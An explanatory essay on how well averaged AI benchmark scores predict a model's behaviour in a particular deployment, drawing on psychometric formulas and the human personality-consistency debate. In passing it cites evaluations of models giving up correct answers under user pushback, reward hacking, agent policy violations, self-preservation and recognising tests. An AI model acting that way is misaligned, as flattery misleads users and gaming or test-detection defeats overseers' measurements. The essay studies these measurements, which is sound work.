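# Whether aggregate benchmark scores predict AI behaviour in specific situations

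## What it means for a test score to predict behaviour in one situation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to many AI models to compare them. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and behind agents that write code or operate a computer. Some benchmarks measure a skill, such as mathematics. Others put a model in scenarios where it could lie, break a rule or help with a crime, and the researchers count how often it does. The main result is usually an aggregate score, the average of the model's results across different tasks or scenarios.

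People deciding whether to use a model tend to need to know how it will behave in a single situation, meaning one specific combination of task, instructions, tools, users and pressures. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios, in categories ranging from honesty to resistance to adversarial attack. A language model graded each response from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a pass. Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed 90.0% of the scenarios and Claude 4.5 Opus passed 89.9%. Suppose a clinic wants one of these two models to answer patients' messages, with access to their records and an instruction to keep replies short. The clinic wants to know how each model would behave in that situation, but it has only two nearly equal averages, and the situation may resemble a few of the 904 scenarios or none.

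### Models by situations

Models' behaviour can be laid out in a table with a row for every model and a column for every situation. Each cell holds the share of runs in which that model misbehaves in that situation, since a model can respond differently to the same prompt from one run to the next. A benchmark suite fills in some of the columns, and a model's aggregate score is the average of its row across those columns. The target situation, whose outcome somebody wants to predict, is usually a column that nobody has filled in.

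Here is a small invented case, with four situations of equal weight.

| | Refund requests | Code repair | Booking | Record summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Model B | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

A company that will use its model equally in all four settings can expect as many incidents from A as from B, so the average is the right number for it to use. A company that only wants code repaired will get four times as many incidents from B as from A. One that only wants appointments booked would do better with B, which never misbehaves in that setting.

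The averages also depend on which columns are included and how they are weighted. If code repair gets half the total weight and the other columns share the rest equally, B's average doubles to 20% while A's stays at 10%. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) reports that weighting its component benchmarks equally changed parts of the model order, and that leaving out either of two components reversed the order of two models on the positive measures.

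Rows as uneven as B's are easy to find. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the top model in Petrova and Burden's ranking, averaged 4.88 out of 5 on their safety scenarios and 4.03 on those that test robustness to attack. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports a wider gap: Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 in a scenario about a chemical spill and 0.21 in one about financial technology. The paper used only three scenarios, however, and presents its scores as an illustration of a method. In *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a test of Saudi dialect and culture, GPT-5.6 had the highest median score, 61.5%, but also the worst result on any single prompt, −44.8% on a rubric that allows negative scores. Gemini 3.7 had a lower ceiling but about half the spread, and the paper notes that people who cannot tolerate an occasional severe failure may prefer it. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) measured how evenly performance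 spreads over the subdomains of 19 benchmarks and found large differences between benchmarks. The uneven ones were more likely to yield aggregate scores that overstate broad competence.

A row can represent a model alone or an agent, which is a model combined with a scaffold, the software that supplies it with information and tools and turns its output into actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, treat the agent as a different object of measurement from the model alone. A buyer of a finished product wants the row for the agent, but a buyer who plans to build a new scaffold wants to know about the model, and in that case the scaffold is better treated as part of the situation.

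### Three questions

Someone who asks whether a score predicts behaviour may be asking any of the following.

- (a) Which of several models behaves best in the target situation?
- (b) In which situations does a given model behave worst?
- (c) How often will a given model misbehave in the target situation?

In the table, (a) means comparing numbers down a column, (b) means comparing them along a row, and (c) means predicting the number in one cell. The averages of A and B fail on (a) because they are equal, while the models differ in every column. On (c), the average of 10% matches how often A misbehaves in every situation, but doesn't match B's rate in any of them.

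Four more invented models show how the questions come apart.

| | Refund requests | Code repair | Booking | Record summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 2% | 28% | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| Model D | 4% | 56% | 8% | 12% | 20% |
| Model E | 9% | 11% | 9% | 11% | 10% |
| Model F | 12% | 10% | 12% | 10% | 11% |

C has a better average than D and is also the better model in every column, so comparing their averages always gives the right answer to (a). The same averages are very poor answers to (c) for code repair, where each model misbehaves at nearly three times its average rate. For E and F, each average is within two points of every cell in its row, which is close enough for most purposes under (c), but comparing the averages gives the wrong model for code repair and for record summaries.

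An aggregate score cannot answer question (b) by itself, because one number per row cannot distinguish the columns. Column averages could show where a model is weak without testing it in every situation, but only to the extent that models share their weak spots. C's results show where D is at its worst, for example, while A's are no help in finding B's worst situation.

People often treat evidence on one question as evidence on another. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, model rankings replicate surprisingly well from one dataset to the next, but accuracy figures do not, even when the datasets are similar. That is a success on (a) and a failure on (c). Its most striking example is ImageNot, a dataset that researchers made as unlike the image collection ImageNet as they could, apart from its size. The main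 model designs of the ImageNet era ranked in the same order on both. However, the researchers trained each design afresh on the new data, whereas the clinic will be moving a finished model into a new setting. Rankings do not always hold after such a move. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared language models' ranks on tests of common sense with their ranks on downstream tasks, and found that a model typically moved six or seven places and that the top three had little overlap.

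A situation that is harder for every model to the same degree raises all their rates but, as Hardy and colleagues note, doesn't change their ranking. *Stanford AIMS Lab's Compass and Certificate* distinguishes a relative score, which gives a direction, from an absolute score, which gives a level. A direction can be enough for a developer choosing between two versions of a model, but a regulator deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs the level.

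### What a correlation measures

Most of the evidence on these questions comes as correlations. Take a group of models, and let x be each model's aggregate score and y its rate of good behaviour in the target situation. With x̄ and ȳ for the averages over the group, the correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The numerator of the Pearson correlation coefficient grows when models with above-average scores also behave better than average in the target situation. The denominator rescales the result to run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation.

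r² is the share of the variance in y (the average squared distance from the mean) that the best straight-line forecast from x accounts for. Petrova and Burden correlated their models' general alignment scores with an index of capability and got r = 0.72 over 19 models. That makes r² about 0.52, so capability accounts for roughly half the variance in alignment scores. The forecast errors still have a standard deviation √(1 − 0.52), or about 0.69, times that of the alignment scores, so even a correlation this strong cuts the typical error by less than a third.

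A correlation between two tests also depends on which models are included. Almost any two sensible tests will correlate across a group that mixes very good models with very bad ones, but that correlation is little help to a buyer choosing between two models that score a tenth of a point apart.

Correlation across models bears on question (a), while question (b) requires comparing situations for a single model. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) makes this comparison for twelve model configurations on nine behavioural evaluations. Blandfort and Pawar divided each evaluation into conditions and measured a rate in each. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, the conditions were academic subjects, and the rate was how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back. They then tried to predict which conditions had the higher rates. Predictions based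 only on the average behaviour of the other models correlated with a model's actual pattern at 0.53 overall, but at 0.89 for reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) and −0.09 for policy violations by agents. So the conditions with higher rates are much the same across models for some behaviours and hardly overlap for others. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that between about 4% and about 97% of the measurable variation is specific to the model, depending on the evaluation.

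Neither kind of correlation answers (c), because r doesn't depend on how high or low the rates are overall. The rows of C and D correlate at exactly 1, but using C's 28% as a forecast for D in code repair would miss half the incidents. Answering (c) requires the size of the errors, and preferably their direction, so Blandfort and Pawar also report the mean absolute error and the signed bias. When they asked models to forecast their own rates, the forecasts were on average 0.19 too low on a scale from 0 to 1.

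### What the score is a score of

Benchmarks measure capabilities, meaning what a model can do when it tries, and propensities, meaning how often it does something it is able to do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives the example of a model that knows how to teach someone to make a bioweapon but refrains from doing so.

A model that cannot write working malware will not write it in any situation, so a low enough capability is sufficient to predict its behaviour. Once the model can write malware, how often it does so in a given situation depends on which propensities that situation elicits. A propensity can also be either too strong or too weak. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1%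 chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, but an overly cautious model would take the $10 and a reckless one would choose the $500. Counting right answers would give both models the same score, even though they would go wrong in opposite kinds of situation.

Reliability is the share of the variance in a score that reflects stable differences between those tested, while validity is whether the score measures what its users take it to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but inaccurate. A thermometer that fluctuates at random can't be accurate in any useful sense.

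If Model B took the four-part test a thousand times and averaged 10% each time, its score would be perfectly repeatable but still thirty points away from its score on code repair. Reliability also depends on what is being ranked. Hardy and colleagues found that agent benchmarks ranked fixed pairs of model and scaffold with a reliability between 0.94 and 0.99, but ranked the underlying models with a reliability between 0.15 and 0.84.

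### A sample of a tendency, or a set of separate settings

Researchers disagree about how to interpret a test suite. Some treat its scenarios as a sample, like the respondents to a poll. They expect the peculiarities of individual scenarios to average out as the sample grows (the Spearman-Brown formula gives the rate at which a longer test becomes more reliable), leaving a general tendency that the model carries into untested settings. Petrova and Burden lean towards this view. In their data, models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others, with self-preservation as the main exception, and they suggest that a general score might predict behaviours outside the test. They leave the comparison with real-world outcomes to future work.

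The opposing view is that a setting has to be tested directly, or at least that anyone who skips the test must justify doing so. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young make this argument about questionnaire-style assessments, in which a model reads a short description of a dilemma and picks a response. They argue that using the results to predict how an agent will behave at work assumes that behaviour carries over from one situation to another, and from a bare model to the same model inside a scaffold. They particularly doubt the second assumption. A questionnaire gives the morally relevant facts in a few lines and often offers a fixed menu of actions, while a working agent has to pick those facts out of a stream of emails and files and can act over many steps. They also question the first assumption, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. They concede that their evidence is preliminary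 and that the question is empirical.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues draw on both views. They criticise single propensity scores for being sensitive to the mix of situations in the benchmark, but they also find that adding propensity measures to capability measures modestly improves predictions on held-out benchmarks.

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI, Chan observes that real-world conditions vary too much for anyone to test a model in all of them. Chan instead proposes testing how well evaluators can predict a model's behaviour. They would see the model's results on one set of evaluations and predict its results on another set, which they are not allowed to run. Evaluators who fail at this probably cannot predict what the model will do in deployment either.

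## What the mathematics of averaging implies

One equation has room for both of these views. It splits the result of a single run, for one model in one situation, into five parts:

result = overall mean + model effect + situation effect + interaction + noise

The model effect is the gap between a model's average over all situations and the average for all models, so it represents the model's general tendency. The situation effect raises or lowers every model's result by the same amount. The model-by-situation interaction is what remains of a model's long-run rate in a given situation after subtracting the average for all models and the other two effects. Noise is the difference between the result of one run and the long-run rate.

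Model A misbehaved in 10% of runs in each of the four situations, while Model B misbehaved in 40% of its code-repair runs and never elsewhere. Both models average 10% across the situations, so the overall mean is 10% and B's model effect is zero. The two models average 25% in code repair, which makes the situation effect 15 points. The remaining 15 points of B's code-repair rate are the interaction between model and situation.

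People who read a suite as a sample of a model's general tendency assume that model effects are large compared with interactions between model and setting, while people who insist on testing each setting assume the opposite.

### More situations

Let M, C and N be the variances of the model effect, the interaction and the noise, and assume that all the effects are independent of one another. Now correlate the models' results in one situation with their results in another. The situation effects drop out, because each is the same for every model in its column. The two columns have only the model effect in common, so their covariance is M, and each column has variance M + C + N. The cross-situation correlation is therefore

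r = M / (M + C + N)

Next, average each model's results over k situations. The model effect is present in all of them and comes through the averaging at full size. The interactions and the noise vary independently from one situation to the next, so they partly cancel, and the variance of the average is M + (C + N)/k. An average over k different situations has the same variance and also shares M with the first average. The correlation between the two averages is M / (M + (C + N)/k), which in terms of r becomes

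reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. The psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published it independently in 1910, Brown in *Some Experimental Results in the Correlation of Mental Abilities*. Stanford AIMS Lab applies it to a 50-item benchmark with a reliability of 0.80. The reliability would rise to 0.89 with 100 items and 0.94 with 200.

Predicting one new situation is a different calculation. The covariance between the average and the new situation is still M, but the new situation's own results have not benefited from any averaging, so their variance is still M + C + N. This gives

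correlation with one new situation = r√(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

*Enhancing Predictive Power by Unamalgamating Multi-item Scales* (Trafimow, Hyman and Kostyk, 2023) discusses a more general formula from a 1973 textbook for the correlation between any sum of test items and an outside criterion. This formula reduces to the expression above when every correlation equals r.

As k grows, the expression approaches √r but never exceeds it. An infinitely long suite would measure the general tendency perfectly, and a single situation is a one-item test of that tendency, with reliability r. *Reliability theory and its extensions*, a set of course notes from the Personality Project, shows that a test's correlation with what it measures equals the square root of its reliability.

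| r | Reliability, 10 situations | Reliability, 100 situations | Correlation with one new situation, from 10 | Correlation with one new situation, from 100 | Limit, √r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

With r = 0.2, the average score on a suite of 100 situations has a reliability of 0.96, but its correlation with the score on one new situation is only 0.44, so it explains about 19% of the variance in that score. Forecasts based on the suite would have errors about 10% smaller than forecasts that gave every model the same score. Increasing the suite to 1,000 situations raises the reliability to 0.996, but raises the correlation only from 0.439 to 0.446.

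If results follow a bell curve, then for two models picked at random, the one with the better average on this suite of 100 situations would also have the better average on 100 new ones about 91% of the time. It would do better in a single new situation about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That 64% falls to 60% with r = 0.1 and rises to 75% with r = 0.5.

Testing a model on more tasks helps predict another broad average because it gives a more precise estimate of the model effect, which is nearly all that matters for such an average. The result in a new situation also depends on the interaction between the model and that situation. If the interactions are independent, as the derivation assumes, results from the tested situations provide no information about the new interaction.

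### More runs

Running every situation n times and averaging the runs divides N by n. It does not change C, because a model that is unusually bad at code repair is unusually bad at it on every run.

Suppose the variance is 0.2 for the model effect, 0.8 for the interaction, and 4 for the noise in a single run. With one run per situation, r is 0.04. It rises to 0.10 with four runs and 0.16 with sixteen, but it cannot exceed 0.20, the correlation between the models' long-run rates.

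Suppose a laboratory can do 400 runs per model and does 100 in each of four situations. Its scores would correlate 0.98 with scores from a repeat of the test on the same four situations, but 0.49 with scores from four other situations. If it instead ran 400 situations once each, its scores would correlate 0.94 with scores from 400 new situations. An error bar calculated only from reruns of the same prompts does not reflect the drop from 0.98 to 0.49.

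*ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributed only 0.6% of the variance in reasoning results to differences between repeats when it compared models, and 1.2% when it compared reasoning strategies. Question difficulty accounted for much more of the variance, as did the interactions of systems with benchmarks and with individual questions. The percentages for repeats probably understate the noise, because they cover only shifts in a whole run. Luck on individual questions would end up in the quarter or so of the variance that the analysis could not explain.

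### Testing the target directly

An evaluator could also use the runs to test the target situation directly. With the same variances, a single run there predicts the models' long-run rates in that situation as well as an infinitely long suite of other situations does. Those rates have a variance of 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. The infinite suite measures the model effect exactly but not the target's interaction, so its scores correlate √0.2, or about 0.45, with the rates. The single run includes both the model effect and the interaction but adds noise with a variance of 4, so its result correlates 1/√5, also about 0.45, with the rates.

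| Evidence about each model | Correlation with its long-run rate in the target |
|---|---|
| 100 other situations, one run each | 0.40 |
| Infinitely many other situations | 0.45 |
| 1 run in the target | 0.45 |
| 4 runs in the target | 0.71 |
| 16 runs in the target | 0.89 |

A noise variance of 4 is plausible because pass-or-fail results are very noisy. If a model misbehaves at rate p, the result of a single run has a variance of p(1 − p). If models misbehave in 10% of target runs on average, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, the noise variance is about four times the variance in the true rates.

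The comparison depends heavily on the relative sizes of M and C. An infinitely long suite predicts as well as NM / (C(M + C)) direct runs, which is exactly one here. If the model effect had a variance of 0.8 and the interaction 0.2, the suite would correlate 0.89 with the long-run rates, and an evaluator would need sixteen direct runs to match it. A suite can therefore replace many direct runs when each model behaves much the same way across situations.

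The two kinds of evidence can also be combined. In the original example, the best weighted combination of the infinite suite and one direct run correlates 0.58 with the long-run rates, compared with 0.45 for either alone. With sixteen direct runs, adding the suite only raises the correlation from 0.89 to 0.90.

Direct testing also has difficulties. The evaluator has to reproduce the target situation, including its users and tools, and behaviour in an imperfect copy correlates with behaviour in the target to an unknown degree. Direct tests can also miss rare failures. A model that does something disastrous once in 1,000 runs has a 98% chance of getting through sixteen runs without doing it.

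### When the assumptions fail

All of these results assume that the situations in the suite are a random sample from one population, that any two of them correlate equally, and that the target comes from the same population.

Textbooks usually derive the Spearman-Brown formula for parallel items, which are interchangeable measures of the same thing. Ellis and Sijtsma (2024), in *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula*, show that reliability also approaches 1 at the Spearman-Brown rate when a tester draws items at random from a large pool and the items' errors are uncorrelated. This is true however many separate dimensions the pool contains, except in artificial cases, such as when positive and negative relationships cancel exactly. In their simulations, the formula could overestimate reliability for short tests with several dimensions, but the overestimate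 shrank as the test got longer.

This helps anyone who wants a reliable score, but it also makes high reliability weak evidence that a suite measures one thing. Stanford AIMS Lab makes a similar point about Cronbach's alpha, a common estimate of reliability based on the correlations among a test's items. A benchmark with an alpha of 0.95 might be reliably measuring how many of its questions leaked into each model's training data.

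Random sampling is itself a strong assumption. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a study of benchmarks that use language models as judges, reports that benchmark builders usually select items for difficulty, diversity or realism. They cannot draw at random from all the situations a model will face, because no list of those situations exists. One likely result is a suite with many near-duplicates. Trafimow and colleagues' formula shows how this can weaken prediction. If 100 scenarios each correlate 0.2 with the target and 0.2 with one another, their average has a reliability of 0.96 and correlates 0.44 with the target. If they are so alike that they correlate 0.5 with one another, reliability, the usual measure of quality, rises to 0.99, but the correlation with the target falls to 0.28.

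A suite's correlation with the target also varies between targets. Suppose half of all situations correlate 0.7 with the general tendency and the other half 0.2. The average correlation between two situations is then about 0.2, and the formula gives a limit of 0.45 for a long suite. But 0.45 is only an average, and the suite will correlate either 0.7 or 0.2 with any particular target. An evaluator can check this for each situation in the suite by correlating it with the average of the rest, but not for the target, which has no results. The correlation could even be negative, for instance if the suite rewards refusing requests and refusing is the main way to fail in the target setting.

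The formulas mislead most when situations fall into clusters. A suite might have 100 situations, of which 95 are conversations and five are tasks that an agent carries out with tools. If scores correlate at 0.5 between situations of the same kind and at 0.1 between situations of different kinds, the average correlation over all pairs is 0.46. The formulas then predict a reliability of 0.99 and a correlation of 0.68 between the aggregate score and the score in a new situation.

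The true correlation is slightly higher for a new conversation, at 0.70, but it is 0.18 for a new agent task. The average of only the five agent tasks, without the other 95 situations, would correlate 0.65 with a new agent task. If the suite contained no agent tasks, its average would correlate 0.14 with an agent task, and its reliability would still be 0.99.

Adding situations can make a prediction worse. Trafimow and colleagues describe a scale whose first item correlates 0.5 with the criterion and whose other items each correlate 0.1 with it. If the items correlate 0.1 with one another, going from one item to five lowers the scale's correlation with the criterion from 0.50 to 0.34. They advise keeping such items separate and letting each contribute to the prediction on its own.

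The cluster example also shows that √r limits how well a single average can predict, but a suite's results contain more information than their average. Stanford AIMS Lab distinguishes two kinds of interaction. If a model's quirks are independent from one situation to the next, nobody can use results from other situations to predict how it will deviate in an untested one. If the interactions have structure, such as a weakness that runs through all agent tasks, a forecaster who models that structure can predict results in untested situations better than one who uses only the average.

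The limit also depends on which models the evaluator compares, because M is the variance in general tendency among them. If M falls from 0.2 to 0.05 while the interaction stays at 0.8, the limit drops from 0.45 to 0.24. Anand saw M fall when the analysis covered only ten current frontier models. Differences between systems then made up 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in scores on three of the four sets of test items.

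### Generalizability theory

In real evaluations, scores can depend on the wording of the prompt and the judge that grades the answers, as well as on the situation and the run. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, extends the same equation to any number of these sources of variation, called facets. Each facet has its own effect and an interaction with the object of measurement, which is whatever the scores are meant to distinguish.

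The method has two stages. In a generalizability study, or G-study, researchers collect results for many combinations of model, situation, judge and so on, and estimate how much variance comes from each source. They need at least two runs of each combination, because with a single run they cannot tell an interaction from a lucky result. In a decision study, or D-study, they plug the estimates into a formula for the design they are considering. If the object of measurement is the model, with nᵢ situations and nⱼ judges, the error variance in a comparison of models is

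(model-by-situation variance)/nᵢ + (model-by-judge variance)/nⱼ + (remaining variance)/(nᵢnⱼ)

Reliability is then the model variance divided by the sum of the model variance and this error. With one judge and no differences in judging, this is the Spearman-Brown formula again.

In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) works through an example with artificial data, in which three language models grade 120 written requests by learners of English. The grades measure the learners' requests, and the choice of model is one source of variation in them. Repeated runs of one grader with one prompt agree closely (median coefficient 0.93), but the reliability of a single grade is 0.74 when the choice of grader and prompt also count as sources of error. Averaging five runs of the same configuration raises it only to 0.78, while averaging four runs spread over two prompts and two graders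 raises it to 0.88. The exact numbers depend on the variances Kishore built into the data, but the formula gives the same pattern whenever interactions are large compared with run-to-run noise.

Anand applied the method to real benchmarks, with 42 systems as the object of measurement (14 models, each with three prompt configurations) and nine language models as judges. The study used 350,000 judgments on a scale from 0 to 5. With one judge, the second term in the formula keeps its full size however many questions the benchmark has, so reliability cannot exceed

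system variance / (system variance + system-by-judge variance)

For MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions, this ceiling was 0.60. Even a million questions of the same kind could not lift the benchmark above it, but adding a second judge would. The ceiling depends on which judges the analysis includes. Leaving out three judges that Anand had included mainly to test the method, one of them deliberately weak, raised it to 0.80. When judges compared two answers side by side instead of scoring each alone, the ceiling was 0.99, although a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second.

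Adding more tests to a suite does not reduce the error that comes from predicting a single target situation, just as adding more items to a benchmark does not reduce the error that comes from using a single judge. In each case, one term in the formula depends on a single fixed condition. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), averaging reduces the variance due to items, prompt wordings and repeats, but the error from choices that an evaluator holds fixed, such as the scoring method, shrinks only if the evaluator averages over different designs.

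Whether an interaction counts as error depends on the claim the score is used to support. In Kishore's example, averaging over four prompts and three graders gives a reliability of 0.93 if the three graders represent all competent graders. The reliability rises to 0.98 if they are the only graders of interest, because their preferences are then part of what the score measures. Similarly, a company whose test suite contains exactly the situations in which it will use the AI, in the right proportions, can treat interactions as part of what the score measures and only noise as error.

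Generalizability theory also separates the ranking of models from the level of their scores. Only the interaction can change a ranking, but a forecast of a model's rate in the target situation based on its suite average will be off by the situation effect and the interaction combined. For a single grade, Kishore reports a coefficient of 0.74 for ranking and 0.67 for levels.

### What broad averages predict well

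Many users of AI models want to predict behaviour across a range of situations. The developer of a general-purpose assistant, for example, may want to know how it will behave across the thousands of situations it is used in. The correlation between a suite average and the average over a new set of situations is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If single situations correlate at r = 0.2, a suite of 100 situations correlates 0.44 with one new situation, 0.73 with the average of five, 0.83 with the average of ten and 0.96 with the average of 100. A modest correlation between single situations is therefore enough to predict another broad average very well, provided the mix of situations stays similar.

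Even for one target, a suite average that explains 19% of the variance is useful when nothing better is available. If results follow a bell curve and a buyer picks the model with the best suite average out of ten, that model will on average do about 0.67 standard deviations better in the target than a random pick. A buyer who could see all ten models' results in the target and picked the best would do 1.54 standard deviations better.

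Small shares of variance can also add up over time. The psychologist Robert Abelson made this argument in *A Variance Explanation Paradox* (1985), using an example from baseball. He asked how much of the variance in whether a major-league batter gets a hit in a single turn at bat comes from differences in skill. Major-league batting averages have a mean of about 0.270 and a standard deviation of about 0.025. The variance due to skill is 0.025², or 0.000625, and the total variance of a hit-or-miss outcome is 0.270 × 0.730, or 0.197. Skill therefore explains about 0.3% of the variance. Abelson put the question to psychologists and graduate students at Yale, and the median of their 61 answers was 25%.

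Abelson still considered skill important because its effects accumulate. A manager choosing a substitute to get one hit has very little control over the outcome, but a player bats hundreds of times in a season, and a team combines the efforts of many players. By the Spearman-Brown formula, if skill explains 0.3% of the variance in a single turn at bat, it explains about 61% of the variance in batting averages over 500 turns.

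In an unpublished reply from 1986, the biostatistician James Hanley objected that there was little paradox. He argued that individual outcomes are bound to be unpredictable when each can only be a hit or a miss, and that the survey's wording, which asked about "skill differentials", may have led people to guess too high. His objection does not affect the arithmetic.

Applying the example to AI models takes some care, because Abelson's calculation includes skill and luck but no interaction between batter and pitcher. Abelson notes that the figure for the manager's choice assumes batting averages vary as much against a given pitcher as they do in general. If some batters were especially weak against one pitcher, those weaknesses would mostly cancel over a season against many pitchers. If their team faced that pitcher in every game, the weaknesses would remain even as luck averaged out.

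The same applies to two companies that each run a model a million times, if model effects have a variance of 0.2 and interactions between model and task have a variance of 0.8. The first company spreads its runs evenly over 100 kinds of task. Scores on an infinitely long suite drawn from the same population of tasks would correlate 0.98 with models' incident rates at that company. The second company uses its model only for refund requests. A million runs remove almost all the noise from its incident rate, but the correlation is still 0.45 because every run involves the same interaction.

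## What studies of human behaviour found

Psychologists have argued for about a century over how much of people's behaviour reflects general tendencies and how much reflects interactions between person and situation. They have asked, for instance, whether a child who cheats on a test is also likely to steal, or whether the most talkative guest at a party will also talk the most in a seminar. They call the correlation between people's behaviour in different situations cross-situational consistency.

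### Tests of honesty

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren a series of tests of honesty, helpfulness and self-control. They reported the honesty results in *Studies in Deceit* (1928). Each honesty test gave children a chance to cheat, lie or steal when they thought nobody could find out. In one, pupils took a written test, the researchers secretly copied their answers, and the pupils then marked their own papers with an answer key. The copies showed who had changed an answer. Another asked pupils to make pencil marks inside small circles with their eyes shut, and the researchers counted a score as cheating if it was too good to achieve without peeking. Other tests used athletic contests in which children recorded their own results, and puzzle boxes containing coins that a child could keep or return.

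Hartshorne and May's honesty tests correlated with one another at about 0.23 on average. Tests that offered the same way of cheating, such as copying from an answer key, correlated much more strongly than tests that offered different ways. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is a collection of habits tied to particular situations rather than a single trait.

They also wrote that one test could not predict how a pupil would act on another, but that ten tests could predict a pupil's average over ten similar tests. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of ten tests that correlate with one another at 0.23 has a reliability of 0.75.

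A year later Theodore Newcomb published a study of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp. He collected daily records of how extraverted each boy's behaviour was, such as how much he talked at meals. The average correlation between situations was about 0.14, and the most common value was zero. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) describes the study as a landmark and says the result shocked Newcomb and eventually led him to leave personality research for social psychology. Yet an average correlation of 0.14 implies that an average over all 21 situations would have had a reliability of about 0.77.

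### Mischel's challenge

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed decades of research, including studies that compared people's scores on trait questionnaires with their behaviour. A trait, such as conscientiousness, is a lasting disposition that people are supposed to carry from one situation to the next. Mischel found that questionnaire scores usually had a correlation of 0.20 to 0.30, and rarely higher, with behaviour measured in other ways. He called this range the "personality coefficient".

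A correlation of 0.30 accounts for 9% of the variance in the behaviour. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone in the top half on the trait has about a 60% chance of being in the top half on the behaviour, compared with 50% by chance.

Better questionnaires could have raised these correlations, but only up to a limit. If single behaviours correlate with each other at 0.14, as they did in Newcomb's camp, even a perfect measure of the general tendency would correlate with any one of them at only 0.37, the square root of 0.14. The low correlations between situations were therefore a more serious problem for trait psychology than the quality of its tests.

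Many psychologists took the book as an attack on the whole idea of personality. Those with a large stake in personality testing strongly disagreed with it, according to *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter published by W. W. Norton. Mischel later complained that the debate had become about whether the person or the situation explains more, when the two need to be studied together.

Some people assumed that whatever traits failed to explain must be due to the situation. David Funder and Daniel Ozer tested this assumption in *Behavior as a Function of the Situation* (1983). They took well-known experiments in social psychology, including Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, and converted the effects of the situation into correlations. These ranged from about 0.36 to 0.42, not far above the personality coefficient of 0.30, which is a fair reason not to dismiss that figure as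 trivial. But the experiments measured how much a change of situation shifts people's behaviour on average, which can happen without changing how people rank relative to each other. The evidence that ranks do change came from a separate finding, the low correlations between people's behaviour in different situations.

### Averages over days

Seymour Epstein gave the best-known defence of traits in *The Stability of Behavior: On Predicting Most of the People Much of the Time* (1979). He had students record their feelings and behaviour every day for several weeks. Correlations between two single days were mostly below 0.30, but correlations between averages over about two weeks were often 0.80 or more. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts a rise of this size, since the average of fourteen days that correlate with one another at 0.25 has a reliability of 0.82.

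Epstein compared a single act to a single question on an intelligence test. People don't expect the answer to one question to predict the answer to another, and they don't conclude from this that intelligence does not exist.

J. Philippe Rushton, Charles Brainerd and Michael Pressley extended the argument in *Behavioral Development and Construct Validity* (1983). They called it the principle of aggregation and applied it to several areas of psychology where researchers had reported weak relationships from single measures. One example was Hartshorne and May's tests of helpfulness. Any two of these tests correlated at about 0.20, but a combination of five correlated at 0.61 with a child's reputation for helpfulness among teachers and classmates. A reputation is itself a kind of average of many people's impressions of many occasions, so the 0.61 is a correlation between two averages. It gives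 little idea of how well the five tests would have predicted a child's behaviour on one new test.

In Epstein's data, a student's averages for odd-numbered and even-numbered days might agree because the student has a general tendency that would appear in any situation. They might also agree because both sets of days contain much the same lectures, meals and roommates, and the student reacted consistently to each.

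### The same situation or a different one

Mischel and Philip Peake separated these possibilities in *Beyond Déjà Vu in the Search for Cross-Situational Consistency* (1982), which studied the conscientiousness of 63 students at Carleton College in Minnesota. They asked undergraduates at the college which behaviours and settings to include, so that the measures would mean something to the participants. They repeated 19 measures over a semester, such as attending class, handing in assignments on time and keeping a tidy room. This let them compare a student's behaviour with the same behaviour on another occasion and with the student's behaviour in a different setting.

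| Average correlation | Single occasions | Averages over occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Same situation at different times | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Different situations | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Averaging behaviour over occasions more than doubled the correlation within a situation, raising it by 0.36, but raised the correlation between situations by only 0.05. Students who were punctual with assignments in the first half of the semester tended to be punctual with them in the second half, but their punctuality did little to predict the state of their rooms.

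The equation for a single result explains the difference. Let M, C and N again be the variances of the general tendency, the interaction and the noise, this time among people, and average each measure over n occasions. Two averages from the same situation share both the general tendency and the interaction. Two averages from different situations share only the general tendency. So

stability over time = (M + C) / (M + C + N/n)

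consistency across situations = M / (M + C + N/n)

As n grows, stability over time approaches 1, while consistency approaches only M / (M + C).

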